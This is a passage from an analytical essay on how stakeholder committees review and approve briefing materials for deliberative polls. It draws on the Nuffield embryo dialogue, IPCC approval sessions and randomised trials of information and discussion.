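The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, appointed an oversight group of 16 for a recent dialogue on the "14-day rule", which limits how long scientists may grow human embryos for research. The council funds the dialogue with Sciencewise, and the research company Ipsos designs and runs it. The council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule* lists the group's members. The chair is a historian of science, and the others include embryologists, lawyers, an ethicist, a consultant on faith and dialogue, a Cabinet Office official and the head of a charity for fertility patients. Ten of the 16 work mainly at universities or research institutes. None of the listed affiliations is with a group that campaigns against embryo research.

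The members receive £160 per meeting and get their papers at least a week ahead. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule public dialogue oversight group terms of reference* gives them only an advisory role. Staff of the council, Sciencewise and Ipsos make the final decisions on the process and the materials, so the dialogue's funders and the company they hired can overrule the group.

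At the second meeting, in September 2025, twelve members met with nine staff from those three organisations. According to the minutes (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025), members reviewed drafts of the "future encounters", imagined conversations for participants to listen to, in detail. Some of their advice depended on technical knowledge, such as corrections about the success rates of fertility treatment. They also wanted the drafts to include more from patients and embryo donors, and asked the drafters to show disagreement within religions and to choose carefully which religion to feature.

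Members also suggested using fewer encounters in each session. Ipsos replied that the encounters worked best as a package, because together they gave balance across the options, but agreed to look for shorter ways to present them. Both positions were reasonable, but the exchange illustrates the limits of an advisory role, since Ipsos, the contractor, was defending its own design and would help make the final decision.

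Danish consensus conferences depend less on a single approved text. As *The Danish Consensus Conference* describes them, a panel of 12 to 16 citizens prepares over two weekends and then questions stakeholders and policymakers at a public conference. The citizens can ask about something the written material left out, but somebody still has to choose the witnesses. In a medical version described by the US National Academies, a planning group discusses the make-up of the expert group. The chair of the experts then selects the other speakers and is urged to include differing opinions. If the chair fails to do so, experts in the audience may speak up for the missing opinion. That safeguard is useful at a live event but isn't available for a packet that people read at home.

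Other guidance contains little about how to fill the seats. According to the OECD, whether to have a board of differing viewpoints depends on the context (see the first section). *Doing Public Dialogue*, a guide for British research councils by Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, stresses time and money for set-up and a promise from decision-makers to respond. Starting early at least gives an organiser time to find a missing group before the drafting is finished.

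### The regress objection

If a packet is balanced because a balanced committee approved it, someone must have judged that the committee was balanced. That is usually the organiser, whose possible bias was the reason for having a committee. Appointing a second panel to check the first would raise the same question about the second panel, so in practice someone eventually has to use their own discretion.

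After Stanford's 2021 climate poll, a webinar audience member raised a version of this objection, asking how the team made sure the materials were unbiased. The team answered that experts with diverse views had vetted them, and cited the participants' evaluations as proof: 83% of participants, including 80% of Republicans, had found the materials valuable in clarifying their positions. This is reassuring about how the materials came across to people with different politics. But participants can find a text valuable even if it isn't balanced, and they can't easily judge it by arguments they never saw.

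Letting each side nominate its own members is a better safeguard, because an organiser who picks the environmental representative can pick a mild one. The Texas rule of inviting the groups that normally appeared before the regulator had some of the same advantage, because the list of opponents existed before anyone planned a poll. Both approaches still leave the organiser to decide how many sides there are, and both favour groups with enough money and staff to take part in formal proceedings.

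Publishing details about the members also helps. Elliott's printed names let any reader see who approved the text. The Nuffield Council goes further with its *Oversight Group Register of Interests* (2025), which has columns for members' jobs, directorships, links to other organisations, grants and shareholdings. A hostile journalist can check these in an afternoon, but would need to know the subject to check a 60-page packet. A register covers money and positions but not opinions, so it may not show that a member with no shares or grants has firm views on the question.

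An independent chair can stop the sponsor from controlling the agenda and make sure quieter members are heard. Choosing the chair raises the same problem as choosing the members, but opponents can agree on one fair-minded person more easily than on a whole committee. In the embryo dialogue, the sponsor appointed the chair and all the other members.

None of these measures proves that a committee is balanced, and I doubt that any could.

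People who share the same values often weigh them differently. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, argues that no formula can correctly resolve these differences. A community can still reach a balance that its members generally accept. General acceptance is also a suitable standard for an advisory committee. If the main opponents have all reviewed the list of members and agreed to take part, the organiser has stronger evidence of fairness than its own opinion.

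In the Texas series, eight separate committees reviewed the materials, and 231 different experts spoke on the panels, 141 of them at only one event. Lehr and colleagues still found the same basic changes of opinion each time, so the exact choice of people probably made little difference. The choice of interests could still have mattered, because the committees came from similar kinds of groups, and repeating a poll would not reveal that an interest was missing from all of them.

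### Twelve seats, allotted three ways

A committee's makeup depends heavily on the rule for allotting seats. Suppose an organiser wants a committee of 12 for a national packet on climate and energy, like the one Stanford used in 2021. The organiser could divide the seats among interests, or in proportion to either public opinion or expert opinion. If the proportions don't produce whole numbers, each group first gets its whole seats, and any seat left over goes to the group with the largest remaining fraction.

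The example takes six interests from the Texas committees and gives each the same number of members. It uses party support among the climate poll's participants to represent public opinion, which Stanford reports as 46% Democratic, 36% Republican and 18% independent. Party is only a rough guide to views on energy, but organisers often have the figures. Its figure for expert opinion is the 97% of climate scientists who, according to the poll's packet, agree that human activity is raising temperatures.

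| Basis | Calculation | Resulting committee |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 12 seats ÷ 6 interests = 2 each | 2 each for consumers, environmental groups, utility shareholders, the oil industry, large industrial users and competing power companies |
| Public opinion | 46% = 5.52 seats; 36% = 4.32; 18% = 2.16 | 6 Democrats, 4 Republicans, 2 independents |
| Expert opinion | 97% = 11.64 seats; 3% = 0.36 | 12 scientists who agree with the statement, none from the remaining 3% |

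Business holds eight of the 12 seats on the committee of interests, even though the committee looks even-handed. If the organiser treated the four business groups as a single interest, there would be three interests with four seats each, and business would go from a two-thirds majority to a one-third minority without anyone's views changing. This is an example of the regress objection. The number of seats matters most if the committee votes by majority. If every member must consent, even one capable opponent can hold out for a correction.

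The committee based on public opinion has a different weakness. It gives weight to the views people held before they deliberated, but the poll is meant to find out what they would think afterwards. Support for carbon capture among Republican participants rose from 29% to 53%, so four Republican members who mirrored their party's views would include about one supporter before deliberation and two after. It is also unclear who could speak for the independents, who have no party to nominate anyone.

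Of the three committees, the one made up of scientists would best protect the statement about rising temperatures from pressure to water it down. Dissenters, at 3%, would get no seat unless the committee had about 33 members, which seems right for a well-established fact. But the packet also covers jobs, food prices and taxes, on which climate scientists have no special authority, and their agreement about the cause of warming doesn't establish which policy is fair.

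It would therefore make sense for specialists to check the factual statements and for stakeholders to check that the packet includes their best arguments and answers them. Surveys of the public could help the organiser find widely held views that no organised group represents. This division works as long as the specialists largely agree. If they split 60 to 40, the same arithmetic gives seven seats to one camp and five to the other, which brings their dispute into the committee. The split also depends on whom the organiser counts as an expert. For catastrophic AI risk, the organiser would have to decide whether to count people who build AI systems, people who study their safety, economists, or specialists in other dangerous technologies, and each camp would have reason to contest that decision before work on the packet began.

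## Who can block the text: approval rules and their effects

The approval rule determines whose consent a text needs before it goes to participants, and therefore whether a committee that splits seven to five can still approve a packet. Published accounts of deliberative polls usually give more detail about who sat on the committee than about how it reached decisions, although the rule can matter just as much as the membership.

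### From first draft to printed packet

In Elliott's schedule, the organiser sends the draft to the advisory committee, the main stakeholders and subject experts in the fourth month, and revises it in response, often several times. The committee then agrees that the text is fair and balanced. In the fifth month, the organiser does a final review, arranges any translation and corrects the typeset pages before printing.

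The schedule has no step for a member who refuses to agree. It also leaves several weeks between the committee's agreement and the final print run when the text can still change, and somebody has to judge which changes are important enough to go back to the committee. The Pennsylvania errors entered at about this point. A strict organiser could send back every change except corrections to spelling and layout.

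Most disagreements start with a small objection, such as a member's comment that a sentence on page 9 overstates the cost of a policy. The drafter can accept the correction, propose different wording or explain why the sentence should stay. If the member still objects, the organiser can arrange a short meeting of the two or three people who care about the sentence. If they can't agree, the whole committee has to deal with it, and only then does the approval rule matter. A written log of comments and replies makes it harder for the organiser to ignore a comment or for a member to complain to a newspaper about something they never raised.

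Fishkin and Luskin (2005) and Fishkin (2018) do not say whether the stakeholder committee votes or whether one member's refusal can block the text. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe how the *Independent* drafted the packet for the first deliberative poll in 1994, with help from the Kettering Foundation, a US body that works with the National Issues Forums. Focus groups also influenced the content, but the description mentions no stakeholder committee.

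The closest evidence comes from the Texas electricity polls, although they don't show what would happen if one member held out. Luskin and colleagues report that the members agreed unanimously, but no rule required them to, and they had good reasons to settle. Many of them later spoke on the expert panels, according to Lehr and colleagues, so anyone who lost an argument over the packet could still make the point to participants in person. The utilities also knew that the same groups could complain to the regulator.

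### Formal and informal vetoes

A member has a formal veto if the rules require their consent before the text goes out. Someone has an informal veto if they can make issuing the text so much trouble that the organiser gives way. Most people with an interest in a packet have some informal power, whatever the rules are.

| Who | Formal veto | Informal veto |
|---|---|---|
| Committee member | Only if the rules require unanimity | Refusing to lend their name, resigning, going to the press |
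| Organiser | Usually, because it issues the text | Letting time run out before a late change |
| Sponsor | If its contract gives it approval of the text | Withdrawing money or support |
| Government | If it commissions the event and keeps the right of approval | Declining to send speakers, or saying it will ignore the results |

Sponsors sometimes have more formal power than they seem to. In Elliott's schedule, the sponsors and the advisory committee both validate the survey questions in the third month. The packet has to cover the same proposals as the survey, so a sponsor who gets a question removed may also remove a proposal from the packet without commenting on the packet. An organiser who wants to protect the packet from the sponsor therefore has to protect the survey questions too.

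A member's informal veto is stronger when that member is harder to replace. If the only environmental group on a committee resigns, the organiser can no longer say that environmentalists checked the text, but if there were four such groups, the other three can still vouch for it. Publishing members' names also strengthens their veto, because readers may notice that one has disappeared.

An episode at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, shows how strong an informal veto can be. Scientists and other scholars write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve the summaries. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck retells an account by the philosopher John Broome, who helped write a 2014 report. Governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from its summary. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became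 "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day. The authors had no vote, but the summary would have been of little use to the governments if its own authors had abandoned it.

Informal vetoes, such as threats to resign, are harder to manage than formal ones. An organiser can set a deadline for formal objections and ask for reasons, but members don't have to give reasons for resigning. Strict limits on formal objections may encourage members to threaten to resign instead.

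### Five rules and forty statements

Organisers have roughly five approval rules to choose from:

- **Advice only.** Members comment and the organiser decides. The oversight group for the British embryo dialogue works this way, and the Vermont panel described by Raab and Sedano may have done so too.
- **Majority.** A statement stays if more than half the members accept it.
- **Unanimity.** A statement stays only if every member accepts it.
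- **Separate cases.** Members agree on a common background, and each side then writes its own arguments without the other's consent.
- **Recorded dissent.** Members agree on as much as they can. A statement that some of them reject can stay, with their objection printed beside it.

Suppose an organiser's draft packet on a proposed waste incinerator contains 40 statements. Of the committee's 12 members, some side with the company that would operate the plant and the others with local residents. The operator's side objects to eight statements and the residents' side to ten. Three statements are on both lists, so the operator's side alone objects to five, the residents' side alone objects to seven, and 15 statements draw an objection in total.

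| Rule | Statements that participants receive | Of these, statements that at least one side rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Between 25 and 40, as the organiser decides | Between 0 and 15 |
| Majority, if the operator's side has seven seats | 40 − 8 = 32 | 7 |
| Majority, if the residents' side has seven seats | 40 − 10 = 30 | 5 |
| Unanimity | 40 − 15 = 25 | 0 |
| Separate cases | 25 in common, 7 from the operator and 5 from residents = 37 | 12 |
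| Recorded dissent | 25 without comment and 12 with an objection = 37 | 12 |

Under unanimity, the packet loses 15 statements, a little over a third of the draft, including every one on which the two sides disagree. Participants might learn the plant's size, its cost and how the planning law works, but read nothing about whether the fumes would make anyone ill. Even if each of the 25 remaining statements were accurate and fair, the packet would still fail to prepare people for the discussion.

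Majority rule keeps more of the argument, but only the majority's objections count. If the operator's side has seven seats, the packet contains seven statements that the residents reject and none that the operator rejects. Unless the organiser marks those seven as disputed, participants will probably assume that the whole committee agreed to them. An advice-only rule can produce any of the results in the table, so its quality depends on the organiser's judgement.

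Separate cases and recorded dissent both keep 37 statements. With separate cases, supporters of each side make their best argument in their own words, but neither side can stop the other from including something false. Participants also have to compare two texts that may not discuss the same points. Recorded dissent makes comparison easier by putting the claim and the objection together, but nearly one statement in three would carry an objection, which could make the packet tiring to read.

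The organiser should ask for reasons before deleting any statement, even the three that both sides reject. Those three may be errors, in which case removing them is right. But one of them might say that both the operator and the residents' group had relied on badly designed health studies, which would be useful to participants and embarrassing to everyone on the committee.

The example assumes that members object only to statements they think are wrong or unfair. Under unanimity, members lose nothing by objecting, so both sides have an incentive to object to more than they care about and trade away the extra objections later. The operator's side could withdraw its five separate objections if the residents withdrew five of their seven. The packet would then have 35 statements instead of 25, but ten of them would be contested, and some of the withdrawn objections may have been correct.

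### What happens if they fail to agree

Veto-player theory, which the political scientist George Tsebelis developed to compare political systems, helps explain who gets their way. A veto player is anyone whose consent is needed to change the status quo, and they will accept only changes they prefer to it. Adding veto players therefore tends to reduce the number of changes that everyone will accept, especially if the new players have very different views from the others.

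Because a new packet has no earlier version, the fallback (whatever happens if the committee fails to agree) serves as the status quo. Suppose the incinerator draft contains the sentence "Some studies have found more breathing problems among people living near incinerators." The operator would rather leave this subject out of the packet. If the fallback is to delete the sentence, the operator can keep it out by refusing every proposal. The residents would rather have a weak sentence than none, so they may settle for "Some residents worry about their health."

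Now suppose the fallback is to print the sentence with any objection beside it. The operator can no longer keep the sentence out by refusing to agree. Its best option is to write a good objection, perhaps that the studies looked at older plants with poorer filters. Participants then learn more. The members, their views and their right to object are the same in both cases, so the change in fallback accounts for the difference.

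If the fallback is to cancel the event, a party that never wanted the event has the most power. This will often be a party that is happy with current policy. A late objection can also carry more force, whatever its merit, because an organiser who has booked a hotel and invited 200 people has much more to lose from a dispute than one who has only written a draft. Organisers can reduce these problems by setting an early deadline for objections and deciding on the fallback before they recruit the committee, when nobody yet knows which side it will help.

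Recent disputes at the IPCC, where governments decide by consensus, show the effect of different fallbacks. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) describes an argument over when to publish the next three main reports. At a meeting in Lima, most governments wanted the reports out in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in 2028. A smaller but growing group, including India, Saudi Arabia and Russia, wanted more time. Some of them said a fast schedule would be unfair to authors and reviewers from developing countries. Vanuatu, a small island state, replied that delay would deprive countries of scientific information before important negotiations.

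Governments failed to agree on a timeline in October 2026, for the sixth time in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could meet the 2028 date only if governments agreed on one by the end of 2026. Each month without agreement therefore made the outcome the smaller group had asked for more likely, whether or not delay was its aim.

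In October the same governments had also failed to agree on a budget, which the IPCC needed to continue its work after December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline until a meeting in March. Having no budget would have hurt nearly everyone, while having no timeline suited some governments quite well, which plausibly explains the different outcomes. But a budget for one year is also a smaller commitment than a schedule for several, so this can't be the full explanation. Even the budget agreement was limited, and Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's group on climate science, said that work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

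### How governments approve IPCC summaries

The IPCC also provides the best-documented example of a text that needs the consent of opposing parties. Its reports go through three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments alone, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). An IPCC factsheet (2024) distinguishes several levels of endorsement. The strictest, "approval", applies to the summaries for policymakers, which are short versions of the reports. Delegates and authors go through these summaries line by line, usually for a week.

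De Pryck has observed these sessions and describes what happens to a disputed sentence:

1. The chair opens the sentence for comment, and the authors answer the delegates' objections or suggest new wording.
2. If this fails, the chair sends the people who disagree to an informal huddle at the back of the room or to a formal "contact group" in a separate one. The choice depends partly on how many governments object. Two delegates chair each contact group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and its work can take days.
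3. Any agreed wording returns to the full session. If nobody asks to speak, the sentence stands.
4. If the parties find no wording that the authors can accept, the governments can record the disagreement, for example in a footnote, or agree to delete the sentence.

A packet committee could copy most of this procedure. The separate meetings save everyone else time, and with the authors present, somebody defends the evidence. Governments also have to agree that the summary is consistent with the full report, which limits what they can insert.

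Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. Many sensitive passages grew much more. For example, the text on an apparent slowdown in warming, which journalists had already written about, went from 54 words to 128. Governments that cannot agree to a plain statement can often agree to one with more explanation and qualification. This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute, but at the same rates a 40-page briefing packet would grow to between 47 and 61 pages.

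When agreement failed, the cuts could be large. In one 2014 summary, on reducing emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures that showed emissions from countries grouped by region or income. The groupings mattered because governments were then negotiating the Paris Agreement, and De Pryck reports that several didn't want a scientific summary to weaken their positions. *Politics of approval*, a study of these sessions, treats the dispute over the groupings as the height of a struggle over how to categorise countries. Some authors complained that governments had turned a summary for policymakers into a summary by policymakers.

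The same approval rule can produce different results. In one summary, governments approved a box about the main objective of the UN climate treaty, and it grew by a third during review. They later deleted a 156-word box on the same subject from the final summary of the same round of reports. Mach and colleagues think the mood of each session and the skill of the scientists in charge affected the outcome.

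A well-supported claim can also survive strong opposition. *Changing climate change* traces the idea of a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed referring to cumulative emissions in a 2013 summary, and governments reportedly approved that part last. The authors had heard rumours of the opposition and had prepared the underlying chapter with it in mind. The text on cumulative emissions stayed in the summary, though by Mach and colleagues' count it nearly doubled in length.

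Comparing drafts misses some of a veto's effects, because authors may leave out statements before anyone can delete them. Authors try to predict which statements governments will reject, and De Pryck notes that this can lead to self-censorship. Vetoes can also block additions. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland tried to add to the 2023 summary a statement that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia's opposition kept it out.

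Governments that want stronger climate policy also use their power to block. At the Lima meeting, France, Germany and Antigua and Barbuda opposed a planned chapter on removing carbon dioxide from seas, lakes and rivers, partly because of possible environmental damage. Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every method that experts recognised. Carbon Brief reports that the governments agreed to drop the chapter and arrange a separate expert meeting on some of the methods. Leaving material out is often the easiest compromise, but it favours a side that wanted it left out from the start.

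A deletion could do more damage in a briefing packet than in an IPCC summary. Evidence that governments cut from the summary remains in the full scientific report, and some researchers want readers to pay more attention to the full report for that reason. Most participants in a deliberative poll have no such report to consult. An organiser could publish a longer background paper, checked by specialists, that stakeholders cannot cut, though few people would read it before a weekend event.

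### The case for and against vetoes

Opponents of a policy have more reason to trust a text that they could have blocked. De Pryck considers government approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing among policymakers, and campaigners have used the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. Similarly, a sceptical participant can see that a group they trust has accepted a briefing packet, though this helps less if the group had no real power to refuse.

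Vetoes can also make reviewers read more carefully and drafters respond more fully. Mach and colleagues counted 886 revisions to one IPCC summary and judged that most aimed to improve clarity, scientific rigour, explanation or coverage. They may have been somewhat generous, since one of them, Christopher Field, had been among the IPCC's scientific leaders. But De Pryck, an outside observer, also finds that most government comments make the summaries clearer and sometimes give the authors a useful "reality check".

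Authors made 598 of those revisions in response to written comments, before the governments met to approve the text. This suggests that an organiser could get much of the benefit through careful written review, without giving anyone a veto. But the authors knew that the same governments would soon have to approve every sentence, and they might have taken the comments less seriously otherwise. The figures cannot separate the effect of written review from the effect of the approval requirement.

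Approval should also make it harder for a party to disown the text later. Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair, told world leaders in 2009 that their own governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership" of it. But the United States distanced itself from a 2018 summary on warming of 1.5°C even though it had joined in approving it. It had the meeting's record state that approval did not mean endorsing all the findings, and later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision to "welcome" the report.

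Packet committees ask members only to confirm that the text reports the arguments fairly, which may make their approval more durable. The organiser should state next to the members' names what their approval means, so that nobody can present it as agreement.

Vetoes do the most harm when the contested statements are the most important ones. Members may agree on vague wording that each side can interpret as it likes, which leaves participants with nothing definite to discuss. Members may also use up the time for testing the draft on ordinary readers by negotiating over wording. A member can even block a harmless passage to win a concession on something else.

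Hostage-taking is hard to prove because the member usually has a respectable reason for objecting. Lindsey Fielder-Cook of the Quaker UN Office, who observed the Lima talks, thought the governments resisting the faster timeline had some serious and genuine concerns. She also suspected they were using some of their other arguments, about staffing and holidays, to hide reasons they would not give in public. Small island states and many of the poorest countries had even less capacity but had not raised those problems.

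Because an organiser can't tell whether an objection is sincere, they can require each objector to identify the exact words at fault, give a reason and propose a replacement. A factual objection should also come with a source. An honest objector can meet these requirements easily. They work best when the organiser records any objection that can't be resolved, because a member who gives a poor reason then knows that participants will read it.

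It makes sense to apply different approval rules to different parts of a packet. Unanimity is a reasonable aim for facts that the packet presents without attributing them to a side, provided specialists can overrule objections that have no evidence behind them. For empirical premises, recording dissent is usually better than requiring unanimity, because participants need to know both the claim and who rejects it. Each side should have the final say over the wording of its own arguments, but not over whether the factual claims in them are true.

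Members may not want to record dissent under their own names. IPCC rules let governments record an objection in a summary, but De Pryck finds that delegates dislike appearing there and usually ask for it to be recorded in the meeting minutes instead. Participants in a deliberative poll are unlikely to look for minutes, so the objection has to appear on the same page as the claim, with the name of the objecting group. The organiser needs to get members' consent to this before they see the first draft.

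## Measured effects of briefing materials and tests of their balance

Committee review of briefing materials is worthwhile only if the materials affect participants' opinions. Researchers have tested this by comparing people who only received information with people who also discussed it. The results are mixed, but the better-designed trials suggest that information alone changes opinions much less than information followed by discussion.

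### Reading about one issue and discussing another

In the first British deliberative poll, held in Manchester, 35 of the 52 opinions that researchers measured before and after the event changed by more than chance would explain. Luskin and colleagues treat everything between the two questionnaires as "one grand treatment", including the briefing packet, the small groups, the expert panels, talk with family in the weeks beforehand and conversation in the hotel bar. Because all the participants had the same treatment and there was no randomly chosen control group, nobody can tell which part changed their minds.

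Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, describe an experiment that separates some of these parts. It took place in March 2002 within a deliberative poll for New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. The 133 participants, from an initial sample of 1,032, considered whether the regional airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger flights, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

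Everyone received a packet on both issues before the weekend. On Saturday morning, half of the 16 small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport and questioned experts about it, while the other half did the same for tax sharing. Everyone then filled in the questionnaire again before switching subjects, having formally discussed only one issue. The table shows how much each half's answers had changed since the first interview. The two opinion scales run from −1 to 1.

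| Measure | Had discussed the issue | Had only the packet and informal talk |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing over local control | +0.313 | −0.012 |
| Preference for expanding passenger flights over ending them | −0.168 | −0.085 |
| Correct answers about tax sharing | +40 percentage points | +6 percentage points |
| Correct answers about the airport | +16 percentage points | +9 percentage points |

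The packet alone seems to have barely changed opinions on tax sharing, and the difference between the half who had discussed the issue and the half who had not is far too large to be due to chance. On the airport, people who had discussed the issue moved about twice as far as those who had not, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think the results differed because the airport was more familiar. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and had mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so many participants may already have had settled views about the airport.

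The journal version, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), reports a similar pattern across seven deliberative polls. Opinions changed less in the polls where participants knew more at the start (correlation −0.61). With only seven polls, that correlation could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that people change their minds more easily on subjects they have hardly thought about. If so, slanted briefing materials could do the most harm on unfamiliar subjects.

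Each knowledge result in the New Haven experiment rests on only two questions. Some participants may not have opened the packet. If so, the right-hand column understates the packet's effect on people who read it. The morning session also included an expert panel, so the left-hand column doesn't isolate the effect of citizens talking to each other.

### A vetted video in Tanzania

A larger trial comes closer to testing stakeholder-approved information by itself. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed 2,001 Tanzanians in early 2015 about how the country should use its newly discovered gas (*How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, 2018). The organisers made a half-hour video instead of a written packet because some participants could not read. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from the three main parties contributed to the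 script and approved it.

The researchers divided the sample by lottery, inviting 400 people to watch the video and then attend a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam. Another 300 could watch only the video, and about 1,300 got neither. Interviewers phoned everyone again some weeks later. The table compares each of the first two groups with the third in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

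| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.14 | +0.47 |
| Support for selling the gas abroad over using it for cheap fuel at home | −0.09 | +0.22 |
| Support for paying the revenue to citizens in cash | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Support for transparency and outside oversight | −0.03 | +0.16 |
| Support for saving the revenue over spending it now | −0.07 | −0.11 |
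| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | −0.03 | +0.10 |

For people who only watched the video, only the gain in knowledge is hard to explain by chance. For those who also deliberated, the first four results are clear but the last two are not. A text that opposing parties had approved thus taught people something without noticeably changing what they wanted. The trial could have missed small effects, since the margin of error on the video-only results is about 0.13 to 0.22.

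The difference cannot be attributed to discussion alone, because people invited to Dar es Salaam also watched the video a second time when they arrived and questioned ten panellists. Six of the panellists had belonged to the study group that guided the project and reviewed the materials, so some reviewers had a second chance to influence participants.

A committee's approval of a balanced text does not ensure a balanced event, because the choice of panellists also matters. Opposition politicians had helped to review the script, but none of them is on the list of panellists, which includes a politician from the ruling party and two officials from the president's planning office. Birdsall and colleagues note that opposition politicians often promoted cash payments, and support for these payments fell. The panel may not have caused the fall, and the Center for Global Development, which helped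 lead the project, had itself taken an interest in such payments.

### American health trials and an Australian jury

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality paid for a trial with a group that received only reading materials. Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, report on 1,338 people in four American cities. They considered whether society should ever limit the choices of patients and doctors when the medical evidence is against a treatment. All of them received plain-language materials about medical research, the quality of care and its cost. The researchers assigned 377 people to reading alone, which they expected to take about an hour, and 961 to one of four kinds of deliberation:

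- a single two-hour discussion in person, without experts
- four online sessions, five hours in total, with recorded answers from experts
- two meetings in person with a week of online discussion between them, six hours in total
- a panel lasting 20 hours over three days, with seven experts.

Across the four formats combined, people who deliberated gained more knowledge and changed their attitudes more than people who only read. Each format also differed from reading alone on at least one measure. That is easy to achieve when there are several measures, and people who deliberated spent between two and 20 times as long on the subject. Still, the two-hour format differed from reading alone without involving any experts, which suggests that talking to other members of the public has some effect of its own. The random assignment was slightly imperfect because recruiters filled the deliberation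 groups first and placed some latecomers in the reading group.

A smaller trial, reported in *Using Public Deliberation to Define Patient Roles in Reducing Diagnostic Error* (Nabatchi, Bozentko and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. In August 2015, 41 people in Syracuse, New York, attended the same three-hour information session about wrong and late diagnoses. Afterwards, 21 went home and 20 stayed to deliberate for about 18 more hours. The trial found stronger effects on the people who deliberated, but only 16 of those 20 completed both surveys, so the comparison is fragile.

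The main contrary evidence comes from an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion afterwards. They suggest that people do much of their deliberating in their own minds. However, a jury's information phase usually includes hearing and questioning witnesses, which is much richer than reading a packet at home. The information also came first, when there was most room for change. The study followed only one jury, whereas the New Haven and Tanzanian researchers could compare randomly formed groups.

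Fishkin co-wrote the reports on New Haven, Tanzania and the four American cities, and he has an interest in finding that information needs discussion to be effective, because that supports his method. Random assignment limits how far this interest could affect the results, but more trials by outsiders would help.

### How a packet can matter without persuading readers

The packet may still be important. These trials measure what people think after reading it, but it can also influence them through the discussion. Moderators are supposed to make sure that each group considers the packet's arguments, and someone who forgot or skipped a passage may hear another participant raise it.

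The rules for facilitators can make the briefing materials even more influential. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide* from the four-city health trial forbids facilitators to correct a participant who says something false, because this would make them part of the debate. They may refer the group to the page of the materials that covers the point. If no page does, they can suggest that the group ask the experts. They may not introduce information that isn't in the materials.

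These are sensible rules for keeping facilitators neutral, but they make the written material the main authority on facts during discussion. If a participant wrongly says that a waste incinerator will release no pollution, the facilitator can mention the page number where the packet covers emissions. If a stakeholder has had that page removed, the claim may go uncorrected until an expert session, where each group in the trial could expect to ask only one or two questions.

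None of the trials measured this indirect effect. To do so, researchers would have to give discussion groups different packets and compare what the groups discussed and concluded. Until someone does this, organisers have good reason to treat balance as important, even though reading alone seems to change few people's views.

### What participants' ratings can show

Most organisers measure balance, if at all, by asking participants. After the 2021 America in One Room climate poll, Stanford published the following ratings, which show the percentage of participants who agreed.

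| Statement | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The briefing materials were valuable in clarifying my positions | 83 | 88 | 75 | 80 |
| The small groups were valuable in clarifying my positions | 83 | 87 | 73 | 81 |
| The expert sessions were valuable in clarifying my positions | 77 | 87 | 73 | 67 |
| The discussion platform tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments | 70 | 75 | 67 | 66 |

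The differences between parties are more informative than the totals. Republicans rated the briefing materials eight points lower than Democrats did, and the expert sessions 20 points lower. If many Republicans had found the materials hostile to their views, the gap on the materials would probably have been wider. The gap on the expert sessions suggests that the organisers should look at who sat on the panels and how they answered, although Republicans may also have liked the sessions less for reasons unrelated to bias.

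However, these figures are a seriously limited test of balance, because participants could find something valuable even if it was unfair. They may also have rated everything highly because they had just spent a weekend in good company, and 91% called the event as a whole valuable. Their answers to separate questions about whether each part of the event was balanced are better evidence.

Participants can judge whether a packet uses loaded language or gives one side three pages and the other a paragraph, but even asking them directly whether it is balanced can't reveal an omission. A packet that leaves out the most awkward argument may get a higher rating than one that includes it, because it will be shorter and easier to follow.

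Knowledge tests, another common measure, have a similar problem. They show whether people learned what the organisers wanted to teach. In the four-city health trial, the questions came from the educational materials, so participants could score highly even if the materials had left out something important.

Changes of opinion are no better as a test, because a fair presentation of lopsided facts will tend to move people in one direction, and a slanted presentation could do the same. In Manchester, 12 of the 16 opinions about punishment changed significantly, all towards less punitive views. Slant could explain this, but so could the facts participants learned. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose by more than 30 percentage points. A critic and an organiser who disagreed about slant would therefore have to argue about the text itself. For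 example, a supporter of prison might reasonably have asked for the number of prisoners per recorded crime to appear beside the total.

### Asking committed supporters

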